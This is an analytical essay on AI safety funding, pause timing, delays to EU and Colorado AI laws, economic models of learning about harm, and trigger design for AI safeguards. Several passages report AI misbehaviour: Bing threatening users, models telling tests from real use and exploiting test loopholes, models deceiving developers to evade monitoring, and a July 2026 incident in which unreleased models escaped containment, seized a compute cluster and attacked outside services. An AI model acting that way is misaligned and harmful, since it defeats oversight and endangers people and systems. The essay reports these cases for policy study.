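*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by the grantmaker Manifund, reports that MacAskill's draft suggests giving away about 5% of a large donor's current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30% to 50% would be better, because future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as anybody's investments. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of a year's funding. If everyone waits until their shares have risen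 tenfold, the same donor would give $10 billion in a year when others give $1 trillion.

The disagreement depends heavily on how quickly the returns to research spending diminish, which nobody has measured. Suppose total yearly funding rises from $2 billion to $1 trillion while each saved dollar grows to ten. If each doubling of funding produces 23% more research, as Cook and Corlouer estimate, those ten dollars would add only about an eighth as much research as one dollar adds today. Saving would then be worthwhile only if AI cut the cost of research to about 1/900 of today's. But Cook's range of uncertainty goes up to about 52% per doubling, and in that case AI would only have to cut the cost by about a quarter.

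The value of today's safety research also depends on how it combines with the research AI does later, which is the subject of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. Suppose people do 10 units of safety research now and AI does 1,000 later. If the two add up, doubling the human research increases the total by about 1%. If human research multiplies what AI can do, for example by giving it the right questions and reliable ways to check the answers, doubling the human research doubles the result.

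Manifund also objects that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI to solve safety comes close to letting the AI take over. This is a real difficulty, because the saved money buys trustworthy research only if the AI doing the research is already trustworthy. Organisations and donors also need practice before they can use very large sums well, which takes years however much money is available.

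The two sides agree on more than their percentages suggest. MacAskill accepts that the best use of money now may be whatever lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* recommends one such use, which is preparing now for AI systems that can do safety research. It suggests that current AI can already carry out many safety procedures that people have designed, but probably can't do the research itself. Money spent on this preparation has option value whether the intelligence explosion comes in three years or twenty.

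### Learning before building

The same choice arises inside AI companies, where the scarce resource is computing power. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computers among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger of every later model. The hazard rate of a catastrophe, in which people permanently lose control of AI, is

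(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and *v* is the speed of those steps. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard rate.

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly hazard and the delay without knowing how productive safety research is. In his scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work. The regulator allows at most 12 months of extra delay, so the transition can take up to 30 months.

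Without any safety research, the danger of running the final model would be 57 times the limit. Research would have to halve that danger about 5.8 times, which would take at least 17.2 months, or 2.9 months per halving, even if every computer did safety research. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, even 30 months would not be enough, and no rule could both keep the danger within the limit and allow the final model to run by then.

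Gan's solution is for the company to use all its computers for safety research for a year, then follow its original development path a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so development that would have taken half of its computers now takes an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Gan calls this threshold the policy's productivity bound.

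At that bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The two figures rest on different assumptions, because the 75% applies only if research is fully as productive as assumed. With less productive research, the risk at full speed would be higher. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning would also leave a risk of 8%, and customers would lose only 4.1%, so evidence about whether safety research works is valuable in itself.

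These figures are judgements, not forecasts, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan took the 75%, and a risk of 40% under strict safety rules, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He then calculated how productive research would have to be to account for the difference. He also cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5% to 10%. He assumes that the company obeys the rule and that the danger ends when development does.

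### An early pause or a late one

A pause lets knowledge accumulate before the company builds anything more dangerous, but the current AI can still cause a catastrophe. In Gan's model, the value of pausing for another month is the knowledge gained multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger from the current AI during that month. Early on, the current AI is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so pausing is worthwhile. At the usual level of safety research, it stops being worthwhile after about 16 months, because the current AI is already dangerous and little development remains for the added knowledge to make safer.

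Learning first loses some of its advantage if research ages or becomes more productive with stronger models. Gan tried both for a 12-month pause that turns capability researchers' computers over to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
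|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both things happen, and even then by just three percentage points. Knowledge going out of date doubles the remaining risk, so it does far more damage than a badly timed pause. If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can raise the risk, by 5.4 points in one of Gan's examples, because the world spends longer with dangerous models.

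A company can also do more safety research without pausing development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a plan that keeps development on schedule and does the extra research on computers that would otherwise serve customers. If most of the research is done early, the plan cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

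Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for moving fast and pausing late. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Waiting is worthwhile only if safety improves quickly enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime.

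Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then at 25% a year for one year, and then slowly again. If the risk starts at 50%, the first five years reduce it to 39%. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years, which reduces it to about 20%, and launch. If the first five years could be skipped, Bostrom's method would favour skipping them and pausing for the same 1.3 years, even though the risk at launch would be 26%.

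Few people would accept a 26% chance of human extinction to save five years, and the case for accepting it depends largely on counting only people now alive. Anyone who also counts future generations has far more to lose from extinction and much less to gain from hurrying. Bostrom notes that, on this view, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk. He leaves that analysis for later work and says his results do not by themselves imply a policy.

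Bostrom's timing differs from Gan's mainly because they count different harms. Gan considers every step towards stronger AI dangerous and therefore wants knowledge to come first. Bostrom thinks the danger lies in the launch, and he counts the deaths of people whom superintelligence might have saved as a harm of each year of delay. He also assumes, without arguing for it, that the burst of progress will follow AGI's arrival. Learning from human feedback was developed on simulated robots, and its success is some evidence that useful research does not always have to wait for the real system.

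Bostrom warns that pausing AI development too early can act like a false alarm and make people refuse a later pause that would help. But the later pause may last only months and training researchers takes years, so someone who accepts his argument still has a reason to pay for that training now.

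## AI rules that came before their supports, and the cost of waiting

After a legislature passes an AI law, standards bodies need time to write technical standards for how companies should comply, and governments need time to appoint the people who will check that they do. The European Union set the starting dates for its broad 2024 AI law before this work was finished, and in 2026 it had to postpone the law's central part. Colorado also passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect.

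### Europe's missing standards

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, banning a few uses and placing strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Large language models did not fit this scheme because they have no particular intended use, so the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while they were still negotiating, and a faster legislature might have passed the law without that chapter.

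The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It gave makers of stand-alone high-risk systems until August 2, 2026 to meet their duties, and makers of AI built into products such as toys and lifts a year longer. The duties are broad. A system must be accurate and robust, for example, but the Act contains no test for whether it is robust enough. European standards bodies are supposed to supply such tests in *harmonised standards*. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply, while one that doesn't must prove compliance some other way.

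The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023, about a year before legislators agreed on the final text, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after the first high-risk duties were supposed to start. The others are still in development.

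The original plan allowed only 23 months for writing the standards, though it left about 15 months between the standards and the duties. New chip-printing machines usually took twice as long as the industry had planned. A legislator who had extended the 23 months by the same ratio would have expected the standards in about March 2027. Many governments were also late in appointing the national authorities that enforce the Act.

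In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to start the high-risk duties only when standards or other tools were ready. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explains how this would have worked. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead:

| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final start |
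|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | August 2, 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that the tools are ready, but no later than December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after that confirmation, but no later than August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2028 |

The final dates are the latest ones the Commission's plan would have allowed, so legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start in return for certainty. Neither version helps companies if the standards are late again. For example, if the standards come out in October 2027, makers of stand-alone systems will have two months to apply them.

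European telecommunications companies wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. That would have kept the duties from taking effect before the standards were ready. But companies' own engineers help write such standards, so a company that preferred not to comply could have delayed the duties by working slowly.

The change entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, so a careful company had already paid to meet that deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dates the Parliament's decision to June 16 and the Council's to June 29, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the Council's date. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on July 8. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates its adoption to May 29, which appears to be a mistake.

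### What the postponement costs

Niestadt reports a Commission estimate that the later start would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Even the higher figure is only about 45 cents for each person living in the EU. If 16 more months of protection from faulty high-risk systems are worth more than that, the postponement was a bad bargain. (The savings may be too low, because the Commission's staff now think that several costs of complying are higher than they estimated in 2021.)

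The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment comparing the savings with the harm. It argued that the changes were technical and that there were no options to compare. But its own movable start date and the fixed dates that replaced it were two such options.

Some of the harm may outlast the postponement. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling new copies of the same type. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay exempt for years if its maker doesn't change the design significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Most software changes often, which will limit the damage.

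Rules that depend less on standards could start sooner. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and this ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although the Commission has never requested standards for them. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, and they could not be fined under the Act for the first year.

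Perhaps the high-risk duties could have started on time in the same way, with provisional guidance and no fines at first. This would have been harder than for general-purpose models, which come from relatively few developers with large legal departments, because high-risk systems come from thousands of companies in dozens of industries. But legislators could have tried it in some of those industries, and would have learned which duties companies found unclear.

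### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. The act covered businesses that used AI in important decisions about people, in fields such as employment, housing, health care and lending. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their software, assess its effects every year and tell consumers about it.

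Businesses objected strongly to the law, and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also had reservations. In 2025 legislators could not agree on a revision and moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Department of Justice later joined the dispute. On May 14, 47 days before the new start date, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with one due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

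By then, more than two and a half years will have passed since Colorado's original act, and nobody will know whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost. Businesses and officials spent that time arguing about predictions, when even a failed pilot would have produced some evidence.

Repeated postponements also give companies a reason to delay their preparations. Suppose a company that prepares on time wastes €30,000 if the legislature then moves the date, while a company that isn't ready when the rules start must spend an extra €20,000 to catch up. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a postponement is above 40%. After one or two postponements, many companies may reasonably expect another. If most of them wait, legislators will again find that companies aren't ready, which gives them a reason to move the date once more. California's regulator worried about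 a similar effect in 1996, when it cancelled its first requirements for electric cars and admitted that battery makers might doubt its commitment.

### Was it timing, scope or lobbying?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, disputes that Europe's problem was timing. She argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time.

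Others blame lobbying. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, says in *AI omnibus* (2026) that it has led industry's calls for a simpler Act since early 2025, around or before the first missed deadline. Political pressure began earlier. In November 2024, three months after the Act entered into force, a declaration called for a "simplification revolution" in EU law, according to a Council press release reproduced in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. When the Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, the Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

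Legislators did more than postpone the rules that depended on missing standards. They also weakened the duty to teach staff about AI and took machinery largely out of the Act, to regulate it under a separate law. Neither change depends on when standards are ready. The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, with more than half of that coming from its proposed change to the staff-training duty. Lobbying and a general wish to cut red tape explain these changes better than timing does.

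They don't explain why nearly all the standards were still missing four months after the Parliament's vote. Business groups also asked for different things. SMEunited, which represents small companies, wanted the duties to wait until standards and guidance were available. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that legislators chose. Governments also had an ordinary reason to prefer fixed dates, even if the match may look suspicious, because everyone would know in advance when the duties began.

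Scope is harder to separate from timing. A law that covers hiring, policing, toys and lifts needs more standards than a narrow one, so it has to wait longer for them. Legislators also accepted part of the criticism about scope when they narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because the old one risked classing software as high-risk when it only added convenience or efficiency. Raposo's explanation can be tested better after December 2027. If companies have had the standards for a year and still can't meet the duties at a reasonable cost, the missing standards were not the main problem.

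Timing explains much less in Colorado, where the legislature passed a law without enough support to keep it. Employers and lenders were already using such software in 2024, so the law did not depend on a distant forecast. Its opponents objected to the duties themselves, so delays did not produce an agreement. The dispute ended only when legislators changed the law's content.

### Why waiting for proof can fail

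If legislators respond to the European case by waiting until everything is ready, the technology may become harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet foresee its harms. Once the harms are obvious, so many businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct, and looking for mistakes early. His advice applies to laws too, because companies build their business around a rule and then resist changing it.

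The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the same problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". According to the report, AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may make ineffective measures permanent, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report reviews the science for governments, with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, and makes no policy recommendations.

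Two of their findings make waiting look worse for AI than for most technologies. First, people come to depend on AI quickly, and at least 700 million were already using leading systems every week. Second, some evidence is getting harder to collect, so waiting does not automatically bring better tests. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a model could pass its tests and still have dangerous abilities.

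Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding a high standard of proof before regulating can prevent people from finding that proof. Companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could learn little from it. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. A subtle bias in how a model describes people, for instance, is harder to measure than an openly racist answer. And many AI researchers work for, or have received money from, the companies that new rules would affect.

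Unprecedented harms have no record. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches made engineers too confident before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues base their historical argument on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues compare these statements with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California bill on AI safety, and the three are hard to tell apart. The bill's opponents also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

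Similar words don't prove similar motives or similar facts. A year before the doctor's testimony, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Tobacco's defenders were disputing strong evidence, while the evidence that AI could cause mass casualties is still thin. Climate change is a closer match. In 1990, an international panel of climate scientists expected to need a decade or more to detect the human effect on temperature with certainty. Singer was right that the science was uncertain, but waiting was still harmful because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

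The comparison is also selective, because it leaves out the times when officials demanded better evidence and the danger turned out not to exist.

Casper and colleagues don't conclude that governments should regulate on guesswork. They want the first AI rules to produce evidence, and list 15 aims for such rules, which include registering models and reporting incidents. An invented example shows why this can be worth paying for. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI product does harm worth 300 a year, and safeguards that would prevent the harm cost 100 a year. Over ten years, there are three choices:

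- Requiring the safeguards at once costs 1,000.
- Waiting for proof that never comes costs 600 on average, because nobody has to report the harm.
- Requiring companies to report incidents for a year, at a cost of 5, and then requiring safeguards only if the product proves harmful, costs 245 on average.

The expected harm of 60 a year is too small to justify immediate safeguards, so a legislator who considers only the first two choices will do nothing. The third choice is much cheaper than either, as long as the reports reveal the harm.

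This proposal is closer to the opposing side's than the tone of the debate suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Rishi Bommasani and others, 2024), partly because it did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. But Bommasani and his co-authors call for a high standard of evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily, and they also favour incident reporting. Bommasani and Casper both later helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it imposes costly safeguards.

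### Three models of learning about harm

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt a technology that may be dangerous, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover the danger.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that makes many industries grow faster but may turn out to cause serious damage. An industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. They assume that people learn over time, so each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. In the model, the best plan is therefore to adopt it gradually, and usually to speed up later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, society should sometimes adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because more is at stake if it goes wrong.

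Joshua Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology. Faster adoption therefore reveals harms sooner, so that regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they find a problem.

The two results are compatible, as a simple example shows. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case using it fully brings a benefit of 10 a year. Otherwise full use does harm worth 30 a year. In some versions of the example, everyone knows after one year whether it is safe, even if nobody has used it. In others, they know only after a year of use, though a trial at a tenth of full scale is enough. These are the average results over ten years:

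| How people learn | Can they stop using it? | Full use now | Wait a year first | Small trial first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As time passes | No | 20 | 72 | 66.8 |
| As time passes | Yes | 74 | 72 | 72.2 |
| Only through use | No | 20 | 18 | 66.8 |
| Only through use | Yes | 74 | 66 | 72.2 |

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions resemble the first row, where caution gives the better result. The last row is Gans's most favourable case for speed. Whether people can stop makes the biggest difference. If they can't, full use now brings only 20, because there is a one-in-five chance of ten years of harm. A small trial is close to the best choice in every row, which makes it attractive to a regulator who doesn't know which row applies. But this advantage depends on the trial revealing the danger, and some harms appear only when millions of people use a product.

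People may also be able to stop using a technology without being able to undo the harm it has done. In the second row, full use now is best only if a year of harm is valued at less than 40. If it is valued at 100, starting at once brings 60 and waiting brings 72. Being able to switch the technology off afterwards hardly matters if the harm is as large as a pandemic.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning at once. In their model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator, but it cares less about harm than society does, or more about the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, and can use taxes, bans or any mix of the two.

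The best policy in this model is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts it as new information arrives. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes and pays no tax. If people learn as time passes, as in the first row of the table, the cap would be zero for the first year. In the third row, the first-year cap would be a tenth of full scale. After a year, the regulator would lift the cap if the technology was safe and freeze it otherwise.

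The company in the first row may well need such a limit. If it gets all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm, it can expect 74 from full use now and 72 from waiting. It will therefore choose full use now, even though society would get 20 from that and 72 from waiting.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better worst-case result than the cap. In the worst case, the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can do no better than steer the technology itself. A company that knows more may choose to stay below the cap, and the regulator can welcome this without asking why. If a company that bears only part of the harm still slows down, it must see a danger in going ahead or a benefit in waiting, and society, which bears all of the harm, has even more reason to be careful.

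They also prove that, when the technology advances in a limited number of steps, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never want to abandon halfway. The regulator has no reason to abandon it because the cap always follows the regulator's current information. Europe, by contrast, fixed a start date of August 2026, and legislators no longer wanted to keep it as it approached. The proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, but an election can change them.

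The guarantee requires even a company that knows its technology is safe to obey the cap, so society may lose a good deal in ordinary cases to protect itself in the worst one. The model also includes only one company and leaves out foreign rivals that would not have to obey. Koh and Sanguanmoo say it is still an open question where to set the limits, who should decide, and how to enforce them.

They call the 2023 pause letter premature in hindsight, since stronger models have not caused significant harm and companies have learned much by building them. This is a reasonable point in favour of learning by use. But under their own model, a good outcome isn't enough to show that a limit was wrong. The right cap depends on what the regulator knew when setting it, and three years without significant harm would probably have followed even if there were a real but small danger.

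Gans's model suits some uses of AI better, and Acemoglu and Lensman's suits others. Hiring software is close to Gans's case, because an employer can stop using it if it discriminates, and a study of its real decisions may reveal the problem sooner than any laboratory test. Publishing the inner workings of a powerful AI model is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's case, because the developer cannot take the copies back if somebody uses them to make a weapon. Europe's timetable roughly fits this difference, since its rules for general-purpose models started more than two years before its rules for hiring software will. However, regulators learn from early use only if companies keep records that reveal the harm, and detailed documentation is one of the duties that Europe has postponed.

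## Designing triggers for AI safeguards

A fixed starting date can come before the standards are ready, as it did in Europe, or after the danger has arrived. A trigger instead starts a measure when a stated condition comes true, in whatever year that happens. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan brought to the US House of Representatives in July 2026, contains one for emergencies. Like any trigger, it has six parts:

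- Officials measure the danger from a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The bill counts any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.
- The judge is the Secretary of Commerce. Licensed outside assessors who find an imminent danger must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
- The level is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.
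- The measure is an order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or use inside the company.
- The lead time is close to zero, because the order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.
- The order switches itself off. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding.

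The expiry dates limit the harm from a false alarm. Without them, an unnecessary restriction could stay in force for years, because any official who lifted it would risk being blamed for a later accident.

### How far below the danger to set a trigger

Most safeguards take much longer to prepare than an order to stop. Suppose an AI ability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *m* months. The ability will double *m*/*d* times while people prepare, so they have to start when it is at

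2^(−*m*/*d*)

of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of six months and a response that takes 18, that is one eighth. If AI became dangerous once it could do software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, the trigger would belong at 20 hours. A response that takes only a month could wait until the ability reached 89% of the dangerous level.

Infrequent testing adds to the lead time. If a company runs the test every six months, its AI may pass the trigger the day after a test, so *m* should be 24 months and the trigger should be set at one sixteenth. In its first safety framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

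The right trigger also depends heavily on the doubling time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts it at about seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can do, which would move the trigger from one eighth to about one sixth. If the ability doubles every four months instead, a trigger at one eighth gives 12 months' notice and the safeguards arrive six months late. If it doubles once a year, they are ready 18 months early. The doubling time may also shrink while the safeguards are being prepared, because AI now helps to develop AI. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, starting from six months, three doublings take less than 15 months rather than 18.

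A lower trigger protects against such surprises, but it causes more false alarms because progress has further to go between the alarm and the danger, and may stop first. In an invented example, progress has a 20% chance of stopping for good before each doubling. The doubling time is equally likely to be 4.5, 6 or 9 months, and the response takes 18 months.

| Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level | Chance of being late if the danger comes | Chance that an alarm is false |
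|---|---|---|
| One half | 100% | 20% |
| One quarter | 67% | 36% |
| One eighth | 33% | 49% |
| One sixteenth | 0% | 59% |

Lowering the trigger from one eighth to one sixteenth is worthwhile here if being caught unprepared is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. This leaves out the cost of preparing sooner when the danger does come. A catastrophe easily exceeds that ratio, unless the false alarms do lasting damage.

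Shortening the response time is better than moving the trigger. If officials prepared enough in advance that the remaining steps took only 4.5 months, a trigger at half the dangerous level would always leave enough time, and only a fifth of its alarms would be false. This suggests using a low trigger to start cheap preparations and a higher one to impose the costly safeguard.

### Dates and computing power

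A calendar date is the simplest trigger. Everyone knows it in advance and no company can manipulate it, but it doesn't depend on what happens in the meantime. Dates work better as a backstop, like the latest start dates in the European Commission's rejected plan.

A *compute threshold* applies a rule to AI models trained with more than a set number of calculations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the number before training starts, since it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of words it learns from). Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8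 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

A threshold of this kind measures what goes into a model, but people care about what the model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned at length before it answered, and other companies soon copied the approach. Such models solve harder problems when they compute for longer at run time, after training is over. Leicht's *A Moving Target* recounts how European legislators added their compute threshold at the last minute, and then the technology changed again. He thinks the leading models of a year later would have been hard to classify under the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by counting later training, including the kind that teaches a model to reason, but it doesn't count computation at run time.

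Better algorithms also make a computing threshold less reliable. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years to catch models with the same abilities. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring ordinary models above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but never lower it, so they could exempt ordinary models but could not catch a dangerous one trained efficiently with less computing power. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, wants officials to be able to lower the threshold as well.

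Even an imprecise compute threshold is useful as a first filter, because officials can easily check it and use it to choose the few models to test. But crossing the threshold is not enough by itself to justify an expensive safeguard.

### Tests that companies set for themselves

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to apply a stated safeguard if an AI system reaches a stated ability. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). On May 22, 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, but it could not rule it out, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards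 included filters that check conversations for help with such weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters).

"We cannot rule out the danger" is a much lower trigger than "we have shown the danger", and it causes more false alarms. Using the lower trigger was reasonable here because the safeguards were ready and covered a narrow subject, and Anthropic could remove them if they proved unnecessary. If the model was harmless, Anthropic used some computing power unnecessarily, did security work that would be useful for later models anyway, and left some biologists' legitimate questions unanswered. The same trigger would be harder to defend if it stopped the release.

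Anthropic also adjusted its thresholds as it learned. In March 2025, according to the policy's change log, it split its threshold for AI research in two. The first covers AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the second covers AI that can dramatically speed up progress. The first threshold gives a warning before AI reaches the second, more dangerous stage.

Such a commitment is weakened by the company's power to write the trigger, judge whether its own model has passed it and rewrite it. In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a third version, saying that two years had taught it much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set the safeguards required at each level of ability and included a commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling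 Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable, though he respected it for admitting this. Commenters discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong disputed whether the old promise had ever been unconditional. One remembered employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting one like it.

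The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. The notes on AI Safety Levels are now in an appendix, and another appendix covers commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework likewise allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

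These clauses are understandable. A company that stops alone loses customers and may not prevent the danger, because someone else will build the model. But the clauses make voluntary triggers weakest when competition is fiercest, which is probably when people need them most. A law that binds every developer in a country removes the excuse that domestic competitors will go ahead.

### Incidents

In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment they were running in. The Institute for Progress describes how they took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Kelley's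 *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for language on containing AI models to be added to the act.

An incident like that can trigger safeguards without anyone having to argue about benchmarks. But the trigger comes after the failure, which is too late if the harm is irreversible, and it works only if people hear about the incident.

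This kind of trigger fires earlier if it also counts near misses. The FRONTIER Act's "critical safety incidents" include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially greater danger, none of which requires anyone to have been hurt. If near misses are ten times as common as disasters, and both happen at random, the chance of at least one near miss before the first disaster is 91%. If they are equally common, the chance is 50%. Nobody knows the ratio for advanced AI, and a near miss helps only those who can respond before the next event.

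### Waiting until compliance is cheap

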